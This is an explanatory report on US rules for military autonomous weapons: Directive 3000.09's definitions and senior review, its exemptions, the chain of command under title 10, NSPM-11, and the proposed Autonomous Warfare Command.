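# Who may authorize, command and switch off military autonomous systems: what the rules say

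## Which weapons, commands and rules are in question?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself once a person has switched it on. Armed forces have had a few such weapons since the early 1990s, and no treaty bans them as a class. In the United States and among its allies the rules are mostly policies. They set out who must approve a weapon of this kind and who may use it, and they require that somebody be able to turn it off. The central text is the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09 for short, which replaced a version of 2012. (Since September 2025 the department has also used the name Department of War, so newer documents have "Secretary of War" for the Secretary of Defense.)

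Much of the directive concerns how to test and build weapons so that they do not fail and attack unintended targets. But a weapon can also work perfectly for someone who has no right to command it. Whether the rules cover that case depends on what they say about whose orders the weapon must accept, and the texts are much less explicit about that than about testing.

### Three kinds of weapon

The directive sorts weapons by what the operator still has to do after switching them on. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...", where engaging a target means using force against it. Israel's Harpy drone, which could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters from the early 1990s, arguably meets the American definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*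 (2026).

A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage" individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. One example is AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which is a drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target. Earlier versions could pursue a chosen target even after losing the data link, but a human pilot flew them until the final dive. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the example of "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves towards a target that a person has chosen.

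An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects its own targets but is designed to let operators step in and stop an attack before unacceptable damage occurs. The directive's glossary classes it as a type of autonomous weapon, while the Congressional Research Service contrasts such "human on the loop" weapons with "full autonomy". The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones in a way that fits the glossary's definition, with an operator "on the loop" who watches and can intervene. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call to attack or abort once an Altius has found a possible target, which makes the drone semi-autonomous when it is used that way.

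So the label depends on what a military permits as well as on what the machine can do. A change of orders or settings can move a weapon from one category to another with no new hardware, and whoever may make that change holds a good deal of power. For the same reason, outsiders can find it hard to tell which category a weapon belongs to. A 2021 UN report described the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous, but STM, the manufacturer, disputes this.

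The boundary is also unclear around the term "specific target group". The glossary includes a particular formation of enemy tanks but excludes a general class of targets, such as a model of tank. Just Security describes a case in between, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. The formation has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The question is then whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it. If they may, it is doubtful that the operator selected those targets in any useful sense, and if the attack then breaks the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

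The 2012 definition referred to "a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported the week after the directive came out, while the 2023 definition refers only to "an operator". This change does not let one machine act as the operator of another, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

None of these definitions is a prohibition. US policy says commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service reads this as requiring people to decide how, when, where and why to employ a weapon, but not to control it manually. Before the 2023 reissue, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared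 nowhere in department policy, despite the common belief that US policy demands one.

The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, and any autonomous system that is not itself a weapon. This last exclusion may become the largest. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published after the White House ordered a rewrite of the directive in June 2026, argues that software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides what to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. A program that picks a missile's target could plausibly fall outside the current policy if a person fires the missile.

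### Four powers over one weapon

Control of an autonomous weapon consists of at least four powers, and different people usually hold them.

Someone must approve the system for fielding, which means making it available for real operations rather than tests. For many autonomous weapons, three named senior offices must agree. Their approval covers a type of weapon and a range of uses, but the directive gives the approving officials no part in ordering a particular attack.

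Ordering a weapon's use is separate from approving the weapon. In the US system, the directive's rules on ordering use apply mainly to combatant commanders, the four-star officers who command US forces for a region or a function and answer to the Secretary of Defense. Their use of each weapon must be consistent with its approval, so a commander who wants to run a semi-autonomous drone in an autonomous mode may need a new approval.

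Directing the weapon during a mission means changing its task, moving its search area or confirming a target. Autonomy reduces this power more than any other, because a weapon that selects its own targets leaves little to direct after launch. Control therefore depends on limits set before launch. Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get new input from the operator.

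On deactivation, the directive requires "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions" and repeats a 2020 principle that the department must be able to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behavior. Neither passage specifies whose instruction prevails if the commander wants the weapon to continue and the operator wants it to stop.

A person or company may hold one of these powers without the others. A software supplier with remote access might be able to disable a weapon that it has no authority to use. An official might lose the authority to order an attack but keep the means of doing so. Describing all these powers with a single word such as "control" hides both problems.

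### What rank do the rules have?

The rules also differ in how binding they are. The Secretary of Defense may be able to quickly change a rule that a drone operator must follow.

| Kind of text | Example | Who can change it | Can a court enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The annual National Defense Authorization Act | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Yes, if somebody has standing to sue, though judges often avoid military disputes |
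| Presidential memorandum | NSPM-11 (June 2026) | The president in office | Generally not at an outsider's request; NSPM-11 expressly creates no such right |
| Department directive | Directive 3000.09 | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense, on the president's orders if need be | Rarely against the department; military courts can punish subordinates who disobey lawful orders |
| Secretary's memorandum | The AI ethical principles of February 2020 | The Secretary of Defense | Rarely against the department |
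| Doctrine | The joint publication on targeting | The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | No; it guides commanders, who may depart from it with good reason |
| Political declaration | The 2023 declaration on military AI | Each endorsing government, for itself | No; it creates no legal duty |

As the right-hand column shows, rules below the level of statute are enforced mostly from the top down. A superior can discipline an officer who ignores a directive, but an outsider has little hope of making the Secretary follow it. The closing section of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) states that the memorandum creates no right enforceable in court against the United States or its officers. The same section subjects the memorandum to "applicable law", so a statute prevails over it. An earlier clause sets aside the previous administration's memorandum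 on the subject in a single sentence.

NSPM-11 also shows how a president can order changes to the department's own rules. It gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue an update of Directive 3000.09, and it requires a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending. The definitions above come from the 2023 edition, and a new edition could change any of them without a vote in Congress.

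Congress has so far mostly asked to be informed of changes to the directive, leaving its content to the executive. According to the Congressional Research Service, a provision of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and to explain it. A draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026 would go further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would write the existing review process into statute and require that supervised systems include a means of intervention or termination. A Secretary could then no longer drop the review on his own authority. The draft is not law. In mid-November, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported that the full Senate had not taken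 up the bill since a procedural vote failed in July, that House and Senate staff were negotiating a compromise, and that the bills would expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress did not finish work on them.

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters for the military's drones. Specialists disagree about whether creating it requires a statute. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, wrote that a new combatant command requires one. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* states that the president can create one under existing law, section 161 of title 10 of the US Code, and that only some of the planned budget and purchasing powers may need new legislation. The second account is more convincing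 because it cites the provision and a precedent, the re-establishment of US Space Command in 2019. The officials in charge are not waiting for the question to be settled, and wrote in a memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, that if Congress does not legislate, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

Doctrine ranks low among the rules, but it has a large effect because it describes how staffs do their daily work. It can also change without the public knowing. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised publication on joint targeting, the procedure US forces use to decide what to fire at, but did not disclose it. The public learned of the revision in June from a Bloomberg report, which NDTV carried under the title *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

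The main texts, in order of date:

- November 2012: the Department of Defense issues Directive 3000.09, its first policy on autonomy in weapons.
- February 2020: the Secretary of Defense adopts five ethical principles for AI, among them "governable".
- October 2021: NATO adopts six principles of responsible use for military AI, including its own version of governability.
- January 2023: the department reissues Directive 3000.09 and writes the 2020 principles into it.
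- November 2023: the State Department issues a political declaration on military AI, which 58 states had endorsed a year later.
- June 2026: President Trump signs NSPM-11 and orders an update of the directive.

Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the 2023 edition revised the 2012 policy without radically changing it, and called the new edition an inadequate response to the dangers.

### The dismissed minister

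Suppose a defense minister has codes that let him launch a swarm of armed drones. The head of government dismisses him on Monday morning, but nobody cancels his codes. At noon he enters them and orders an attack. What should the drones do?

A system tied to the person attacks, because the codes prove that the man giving the order is who he claims to be. A system tied to the office rejects his order and waits for his successor's. A system tied to the law carries out an order only if the law permits it, which depends partly on whether the person giving it may do so. It would also reject an order from the successor to bomb a hospital full of patients, whereas a system tied to the office would carry out that order.

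Each arrangement has problems. Machines check credentials, which work for whoever holds them. A system designed to accept orders from the holder of an office will therefore keep accepting them from the same person until somebody updates the list of office-holders, and the keeper of that list gains a power that no constitution mentions. If the minister disputes his dismissal and two people claim the post, tying the system to the office does not settle whose orders it should accept. Tying the system to the law would help, but somebody has to write down the legal conditions and decide the doubtful cases. A machine that wrongly rejects a lawful order during a battle may also get its own side killed.

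The American texts contain pieces of all three. NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". The individuals, their designation and the lawfulness of their aim usually agree, but the definition does not settle what a weapon should do when they conflict. Directive 3000.09 does not settle this either. It requires protection against interference by "unauthorized parties", but its glossary does not define the term, so it is unclear whether it covers the dismissed minister, who has no legal authority but whom the software still recognizes as authorized.

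This gap matters less in a force made up of people. The minister's order has to pass through a duty officer, a commander and several pilots, any of whom may have heard the news. They can telephone someone, stall or refuse. Nobody had to specify this in advance, because people already know who is in charge and what is plainly illegal. They are not reliable, and soldiers have carried out many orders they should have refused. But when a machine replaces them, the only checks left on that part of the route are the ones someone thought to build in.

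The number of people between a minister's order and the weapon may well fall. The targeting publication of April 2026 envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, so on the official account this is planned but not yet practised. Industry is moving the same way. Just Security quotes Anduril's description of teams of autonomous systems "under the command of a single human operator", which would leave only that operator to notice if the minister had lost office. Russia's V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence describes as autonomous, can reportedly select and attack targets where no radio signal gets through. If a minister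 launched such a weapon and was then replaced, his successor could not call it back.

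## Who must approve an autonomous weapon before the US military fields it?

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the official text of Directive 3000.09, requires three officials to approve an autonomous weapon at each of two stages, a procedure called the senior review (paragraph 1.2.c). Before formal development, the approvers are the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US officer. Before the military fields the finished weapon, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, along with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees the buying and upkeep of equipment.

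Each of the three officials has a veto, since the directive does not provide for a majority vote. Its flow chart ends either in permission to proceed or in the instruction "Do not develop or field the system", although the Deputy Secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive names posts rather than people and sets no expiry date for approval, so a weapon stays approved after all the officials who approved it have left, as long as the weapon and its uses do not change substantially.

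In major programs, formal development begins at "Milestone B", when the department commits to engineering a product. In smaller ones, it begins after a preliminary design review. Research and early prototypes can go ahead without the senior officials' approval. But putting a prototype into operational use counts as fielding, so a unit that wants to take an experimental drone swarm into combat cannot avoid the second review by calling it a trial.

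The military department or agency building the weapon submits it for review. A working group from the Defense Department's policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and testing offices and the Joint Staff helps the officials who review it. Only federal employees and active-duty service members may join the group, which excludes the manufacturers' employees.

The directive does not name the official who decides whether a weapon needs the review, and Human Rights Watch called for clarity on this point. Programs that claim an exemption must document the claim before formal development and again before fielding. They can ask the working group for advice.

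The public does not know how often the senior review has taken place. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through it, according to a report quoted by Human Rights Watch. In January 2023 a department official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons. The department was still "largely unforthcoming" about its use of the directive in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress should know more than the public because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 requires annual reports to the defense committees, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

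### What the reviewers must verify

Section 4 of the directive lists seven items for each review. The first review examines designs and plans, and the second examines what the builders have achieved.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of judgment | Equipment, doctrine and training have been shown to allow this, and to allow careful and lawful use |
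| Limits on an attack | The weapon will stay within a time, an area and other limits consistent with its users' intentions, or else stop or ask for input | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the planned way of using it account for this risk | No separate item |
| Failure and tampering | The design minimizes the probability and consequences of failures | The safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
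| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests assess the weapon under such conditions and show that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Training | No separate item | Operators and commanders have, and use, adequate training and doctrine |
| Controls | No separate item | Trained operators can understand the controls, see the system's status, and activate and deactivate functions |
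| AI principles | Plans exist to comply with the department's AI principles | Use of the AI will comply with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

A weapon that passed all these checks would probably be much safer than one that had not, but none of them requires the reviewers to establish whose orders the weapon will accept. The items on tampering and testing come closest, though they do not settle the case of the dismissed minister.

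### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's structure confirms that this phrase does not require a human in the loop. Paragraph 1.2.a applies it to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. If it required a person to approve each target, no autonomous weapon could pass the senior review, and the review would be pointless.

A commander can exercise judgment over the use of force before a weapon finds its target. She does so, for example, when she knows how well a munition recognizes tanks, chooses a valley without civilian traffic and limits the search to thirty minutes, even if nobody sees the tanks before the munition hits them.

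How much human judgment is enough depends on the case. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government white paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term". According to the white paper, the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. Just Security reports that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described the standard as deliberately vague, for much the same reason.

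A practical reason for flexibility is that a ship's crew facing a volley of missiles has seconds to respond, and could lose the ship if somebody had to approve each interception. But a flexible standard gives reviewers no threshold to apply. Two groups of officials could examine the same munition, reach opposite conclusions and both comply with the directive. How strict the standard is therefore depends heavily on who holds the four posts.

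The directive allows a fully autonomous offensive weapon once the senior officials have approved it. Whether the military has authorized one depends on those approvals, which the department does not publish. Just Security also suggests that, on a natural reading, the directive means the US military does not currently authorize any such weapon, but this goes further than the text.

### Weapons that skip the review

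Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four groups of weapons from the senior review. Three of the exemptions apply only to "materiel" targets, which roughly means equipment rather than people.

- Semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which the military intends them to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed installations or crewed platforms, such as ships, against materiel targets. The attack must be "time-critical" or a "saturation" attack, meaning one that overwhelms the defenders by numbers.
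- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against materiel targets.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets, for example some kinds of electronic jamming.

An exempt weapon must still meet the directive's rules on design, testing and operator training. It also needs a legal review and approval through the ordinary purchasing system. It gets no other checks, so the quality of these matters more.

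The department has been speeding up some of these reviews. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons, many of which would fit the second exemption when they protect a staffed base under an operator's supervision. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The memo provides for interim approvals where tests show low or manageable risk, and an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, so refusing takes more work than approving. These changes may be reasonable for weapons that shoot down drones over a base, but they make the less demanding of the two approval routes even easier.

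The exclusions in paragraph 1.1.b have a larger effect than the exemptions, because none of the directive's rules apply to an excluded system. They cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unexploded ordnance, and systems that are not weapons. Some of these exclusions are harmless, such as the one for unguided bombs, which don't select targets. But an AI program that chose enemy computer networks and disabled them without asking anyone would need no approval under the directive, however much damage it could do.

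### Five systems

The rules are easier to understand when applied to particular weapons.

A crewed warship may carry interceptors that can fire at incoming missiles by themselves while an operator watches and can stop them. This operator-supervised autonomous weapon needs no senior review, because the incoming missiles are materiel and the ship has people on board. The exemption depends on how the crew uses the system. If the captain wanted to use it to search for boats that were not attacking, or to run it with no operator able to intervene, the navy would first need the senior officials' approval.

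A loitering munition that may attack any tank of one model within an area is an autonomous weapon. Although a person chose the area, the munition selects the tank, and a model of tank is not a "specific target group". No exemption applies, so the munition needs both reviews. An abort button would make it operator-supervised but would not exempt it, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defense.

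The same munition is semi-autonomous when an operator has picked out a particular formation for it to attack. If the army intends only that use, the munition is exempt from the senior review. But paragraph 1.2.c expressly covers weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so if the army means to keep the any-tank mode available, the munition needs the review even if crews rarely use that mode. The outcome would therefore depend on what the army had written down about its intentions.

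The restriction to one formation may also depend more on procedure than on technology. Under the glossary, a missile that locks on to its target after launch is semi-autonomous if it relies on its users' tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that its sensor finds only the selected targets. If a different tank drove into view, the missile might hit it and still count as semi-autonomous under the policy.

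An autonomous armed boat that escorts an uncrewed vessel falls under the third exemption if an operator supervises it and it selects only materiel targets. Without a supervising operator, it needs the senior review. This exemption is looser than the one for crewed ships. The defense of a crewed ship must be "local" and must respond to a time-critical or saturation attack, but neither condition applies to the escort. The escort could therefore engage a distant threat even when there is plenty of time to ask a person. The directive also does not explain how to treat an approaching boat that is itself equipment but carries a crew. For the meaning of "materiel", it refers to the department's dictionary.

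AI planning software that proposes targets and matches them with available aircraft probably falls under the exclusion for systems that are not weapons, as long as people decide what to attack. But the directive's glossary lists "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets" among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform. The directive's testing and training rules therefore apply to a program that ranks targets if engineers build it into a weapon, but not if it runs separately on a server at headquarters. If the software could also launch missiles, the software and missiles together would seem to meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive does not specify whether reviewers should treat them as one system.

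### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The basic procedure dates from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which required three senior approvals at each of the two stages. The 2023 edition changed some details.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Military approver | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice Chairman |
| Civilian approvers | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, at both stages | Under Secretary for Policy at both stages, with Research and Engineering before development and Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding |
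| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, geographic area and other constraints |
| Supervised defense exempt from review | Crewed platforms and installations, with people barred as targets | Also networked defense and the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, against materiel targets only |
| Lost communications | A specific rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | No such rule |
| "Specific target group" | Not defined | Defined, with examples |
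| Changes to an approved weapon | No express rule on when they need a new review | New review if algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially |
| Artificial intelligence | Not mentioned | Weapons that use AI must follow the department's AI principles |

Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change" and that one aim had been to clarify the language. The department also had to reissue directives at set intervals, according to its announcement, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, but advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that it placed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The think tank CNAS, however, called the revision the first major policy update since the 2012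 directive when it introduced an annotated copy by Scharre (2023), who had led the drafting of the 2012 version.

Horowitz's description fits the approval procedure, which hardly changed. The new Under Secretaries appear because Congress had split the old acquisition office in two. The rule on modified weapons is significant because engineers can change an AI system with a software update. If an update substantially changed which targets a weapon could attack, the weapon would now have to go back to the senior officials for approval. But the directive does not define "substantially".

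The 2023 text drops a 2012 rule that bears on who may command these weapons. The rule required designers to ensure that if an uncrewed platform carrying a semi-autonomous weapon lost contact with its base, the weapon would engage only targets that "an authorized human operator" had already selected. The deletion probably has little practical effect, because a weapon that the military intended to choose new targets after losing contact would count as autonomous and need a senior review. But the old rule required the person who selected the targets to have authority, while the current definition of a semi-autonomous weapon refers only to "an operator".

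### After approval

Once the officials have approved a weapon, the directive regulates how people must act when using it but does not identify who may decide to use it. Paragraph 1.2.b requires "persons who authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" these weapons to take appropriate care and comply with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are the orders stating when, where and against whom forces may use force. The directive does not set a minimum rank for authorizing an attack or address whether a junior officer may release a munition that will search for targets for an hour.

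The directive's most concrete provisions concern operators. A weapon's controls must provide procedures for activating and deactivating functions, and must show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The military departments must certify that operators are trained to use the weapon. But the directive does not state when operators may switch a function off on their own initiative.

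Combatant commanders have five duties under section 2.12:

1. They must use each weapon consistently with its design, testing, operator training, doctrine and approval.
2. They must employ it with appropriate care, lawfully and within the rules of engagement.
3. They must not let anyone use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the four exemptions unless the senior officials have specifically approved it.
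4. They must include these weapons in operational planning where appropriate.
5. They must report, through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, which needs such weapons could meet.

The third duty comes closest to assigning authority over use, but it only limits the commander's choices. Section 2.12 does not specify whether the commander must order each use personally or may let a subordinate do so.

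An ordinary explanation for the omission is that the directive is a policy about weapons, and authority to use force comes from operational orders, as it does for any other missile. That explanation is fair but incomplete, because with an ordinary missile a pilot or gunner still picks the target after the order arrives. An officer who releases an autonomous weapon leaves that choice to the machine, and it would be reasonable for the policy to specify who may do this.

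### Proposals for the next edition

NSPM-11's order to update the directive prompted proposals to change what counts as an autonomous weapon. Horowitz told Breaking Defense in 2026 that the department had announced an update before the memorandum, and that it made sense to adapt the policy as the technology changed.

In a CSIS proposal to treat targeting software as a weapon system, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande would extend the directive's definition to "any agent" that can select and engage targets by itself once activated, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. They argue that this follows the directive's logic, because the existing definition depends on who selects the target, not on what the system is made of. Their main example is Delta, Ukrainian software that helps commanders coordinate around 400 types of drones. They expect such software eventually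 to make decisions at every stage from detecting a target to attacking it.

The argument is strong where software chooses the target and orders the attack. It would be strange to require three senior officials to approve a single munition but not a program that directs a thousand of them. But Bondar and Mande also write that the directive would then cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That is much broader than their definition and would include the planning software described above, even if people made every decision, and perhaps a program that schedules ammunition deliveries. Their narrower definition would be easier to apply.

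Bondar and Mande's word "capable" could matter as much as the extension to software. The current exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use them. Under a test based purely on capability, the tank munition would need a senior review whenever it could hunt for any tank, even if the army promised to use it only against selected formations. That would close a gap in the current rules, but it would also send more weapons to the reviewers when Bondar and Mande want the military to move faster.

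Just Security opposes an overhaul and proposes tightening the existing definitions. The department would first clarify how narrow a "specific target group" has to be, which should settle the case of the scattered tank formation. A revised definition could, for instance, limit how old a sighting may be when the attack begins. The department would also decide how to classify what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out sequences of actions alongside human staff. It is unclear whether such an agent is a weapon, part of a weapon or neither.

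The CSIS proposal would require the senior officials' approval for more systems, while Just Security's would clarify which systems already need it. Neither proposal would add a rule on who may order the use of an approved weapon.

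## Who in the US chain of command may give autonomous forces orders?

US law has no separate chain of command for autonomous weapons. Orders to a drone swarm that picks its own targets go through the same officials as orders to an infantry battalion.

The Constitution divides control of the armed forces between the President and Congress. Article II makes the President commander in chief. Article I lets Congress declare war, raise and fund armies and a navy, and make rules for governing them. The Senate votes on senior appointments. So Congress could refuse to fund armed drones or ban particular uses of them, but it could not put them under the command of anyone who does not answer to the President.

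Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces, adds the Secretary of Defense to the chain of command. Section 113 requires the Secretary to be a Senate-confirmed civilian. Former career officers must have been off active duty for at least seven years, although Congress has waived this rule for individuals. The Secretary has "authority, direction, and control" over the Department of Defense, subject to the President's direction.

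### From the President to the operator

Chapter 6 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Combatant Commands* (2024), sets out the rest of the chain of command. Congress enacted most of the chapter in 1986. Under section 162, the chain runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense, then to the combatant commander. Section 164 lets each combatant commander set the chain below them.

Suppose the President decides to destroy a hostile state's missile boats with a swarm of autonomous drones. The order would normally travel like this:

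1. The President gives the order to the Secretary.
2. The Secretary passes it to the commander of US Central Command, perhaps adding limits on targets and timing.
3. That commander gives the mission to a subordinate admiral, who chooses a task force.
4. The task force commander orders a unit to launch.
5. An operator sets the search area and activates the drones.

Section 164 lets a combatant commander employ forces "as he considers necessary" for the missions he already has. If his mission is to keep a strait open, he may not need a new order from Washington to attack each boat. He can also assign command functions to subordinates. Neither section 164 nor Directive 3000.09 sets a minimum rank for ordering an attack by an autonomous weapon, so any such limit has to come from the orders and rules of engagement for the operation.

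The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the highest-ranking US officer, is not in this chain of command. Section 163 lets the President route communications with combatant commanders through the Chairman and lets the Secretary make him responsible for overseeing their activities. But this oversight "does not confer any command authority on the Chairman". If the order to launch the swarm reached him, he could pass it on or advise against it, but he could not lawfully change or cancel it. However, if a command network released orders only after the Chairman's staff had entered a code, he would in practice gain a veto that the statute does not give him.

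The Secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force are also outside the chain of command. They recruit, train and equip forces, then assign them to combatant commands as the Secretary of Defense directs. Moving a force from one command to another requires the Secretary of Defense's authority and must follow procedures that the President has approved.

### "Unless otherwise directed by the President"

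The chain of command in section 162 is a default that applies "unless otherwise directed by the President." A President could therefore bypass the Secretary and give orders directly to the combatant commander. Section 164 has a similar exception for the lower levels, where the combatant commander's powers apply unless the President or the Secretary directs otherwise. Together, the two exceptions would let a President order a particular drone unit to attack without going through anyone in between.

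The statute does not require the President to put such a direction in writing, have it countersigned or tell Congress. An officer might therefore receive an unusual order by telephone and have nothing else by which to judge it.

With conventional forces, a President who skipped several levels of command still needed pilots, gunners and many others to carry out the order. A direct data link to autonomous drones could make most of them unnecessary. Nothing in section 162 would prevent such a link today, but the technology to use one fully is only now becoming available.

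The exception covers only the route an order takes, so it does not make an illegal attack legal. The law is less clear about whom the President may add to the chain. Section 152 bars the Chairman from exercising military command. The Constitution's Appointments Clause also requires anyone who exercises significant government authority to be properly appointed to an office. A White House adviser could therefore relay the President's order but probably could not issue a new one.

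### A new command for drones

The Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 would be the twelfth combatant command. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, it is meant to build and provide autonomous and robotic capabilities for the whole military. Hegseth also wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the control over people, money and purchasing that the Army or Navy has.

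An interim organization, Project Agincourt, is planning the command. Owen West, on leave as director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, lead it. They work through an office for unmanned systems whose creation Hegseth ordered in a summer memo (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). According to National Law Review, the office will probably stay small and recommend how the services should spend their money, while the services keep most of the purchasing funds.

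West and Strasiser report directly to Hegseth, according to Vincent. This gives them considerable influence but no command over forces. Their one-page memorandum of 30 November set deadlines for the whole department, and its addressees included the combatant commanders, all of whom far outrank a senior chief petty officer. It can bind them only because the Secretary stands behind it. The main dates are:

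- 4 December 2026: send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on careers in robotics.
- 31 December 2026: confer with Congress on purchasing and service-like powers.
- 7 January 2027: nominate a commander.
- 1 October 2027: reach initial operational capability.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed a similar command in June, in section 917 of its defense bill for fiscal year 2027. A committee staffer told reporters that Ukraine's creation of a separate drone service partly inspired the proposal, according to Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026).

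| | Hegseth's proposal | The Senate committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Autonomous Warfare Command | Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command |
| Commander | Four-star officer | Four-star officer |
| Budget and purchasing | Powers like those of Special Operations Command | Its own budget line, with more limited purchasing powers |
| Other features | New careers in robotics, which the services would create | Dedicated careers, powers over operational testing, and a component command from each service |
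| Status | Planned for October 2027 | In a bill that Congress had not passed by mid-November 2026 |

The committee's version would permit but not require the new command, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DoD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). Outside Congress, the Air & Space Forces Association told the committee's leaders that the command "would greatly complicate" how the services develop, buy and use unmanned systems (AFA, 2026). The association supports two services that would lose some control over their drones, so its opposition is unsurprising, but its concern about use is serious. If one headquarters prepared the drones and another fought with them, the two could disagree about who decided where the drones went. Experts who spoke to Responsible Statecraft predicted redundancy and mission creep, the gradual spread of an organization into tasks beyond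 its original purpose.

### Does the new command need a statute?

Like Vincent, The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* says Congress must approve the command first, but National Law Review says the President can rely on section 161.

Section 161 supports National Law Review's account. It directs the President, acting through the Secretary of Defense and with the advice of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to establish combatant commands and decide what forces they have. The President does not need Congress's permission to establish a command, but must notify and brief Congress within 60 days of doing so, except during hostilities or an imminent threat of them. Obama approved the abolition of Joint Forces Command under section 161 in January 2011, and Trump ordered the establishment of Space Command under it in December 2018.

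A combatant command can exist without a statute of its own. The commands for Africa, the Middle East and Europe have done so for years, and sections 911 to 913 of Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's text, would write them into title 10.

The President can already create commands, so the new command itself needs no new statute. But Hegseth plans to give it the same budget and purchasing powers as Special Operations Command, which has its own section in title 10, and National Law Review notes that this may need legislation. That is probably why section 917 would be useful to the Pentagon.

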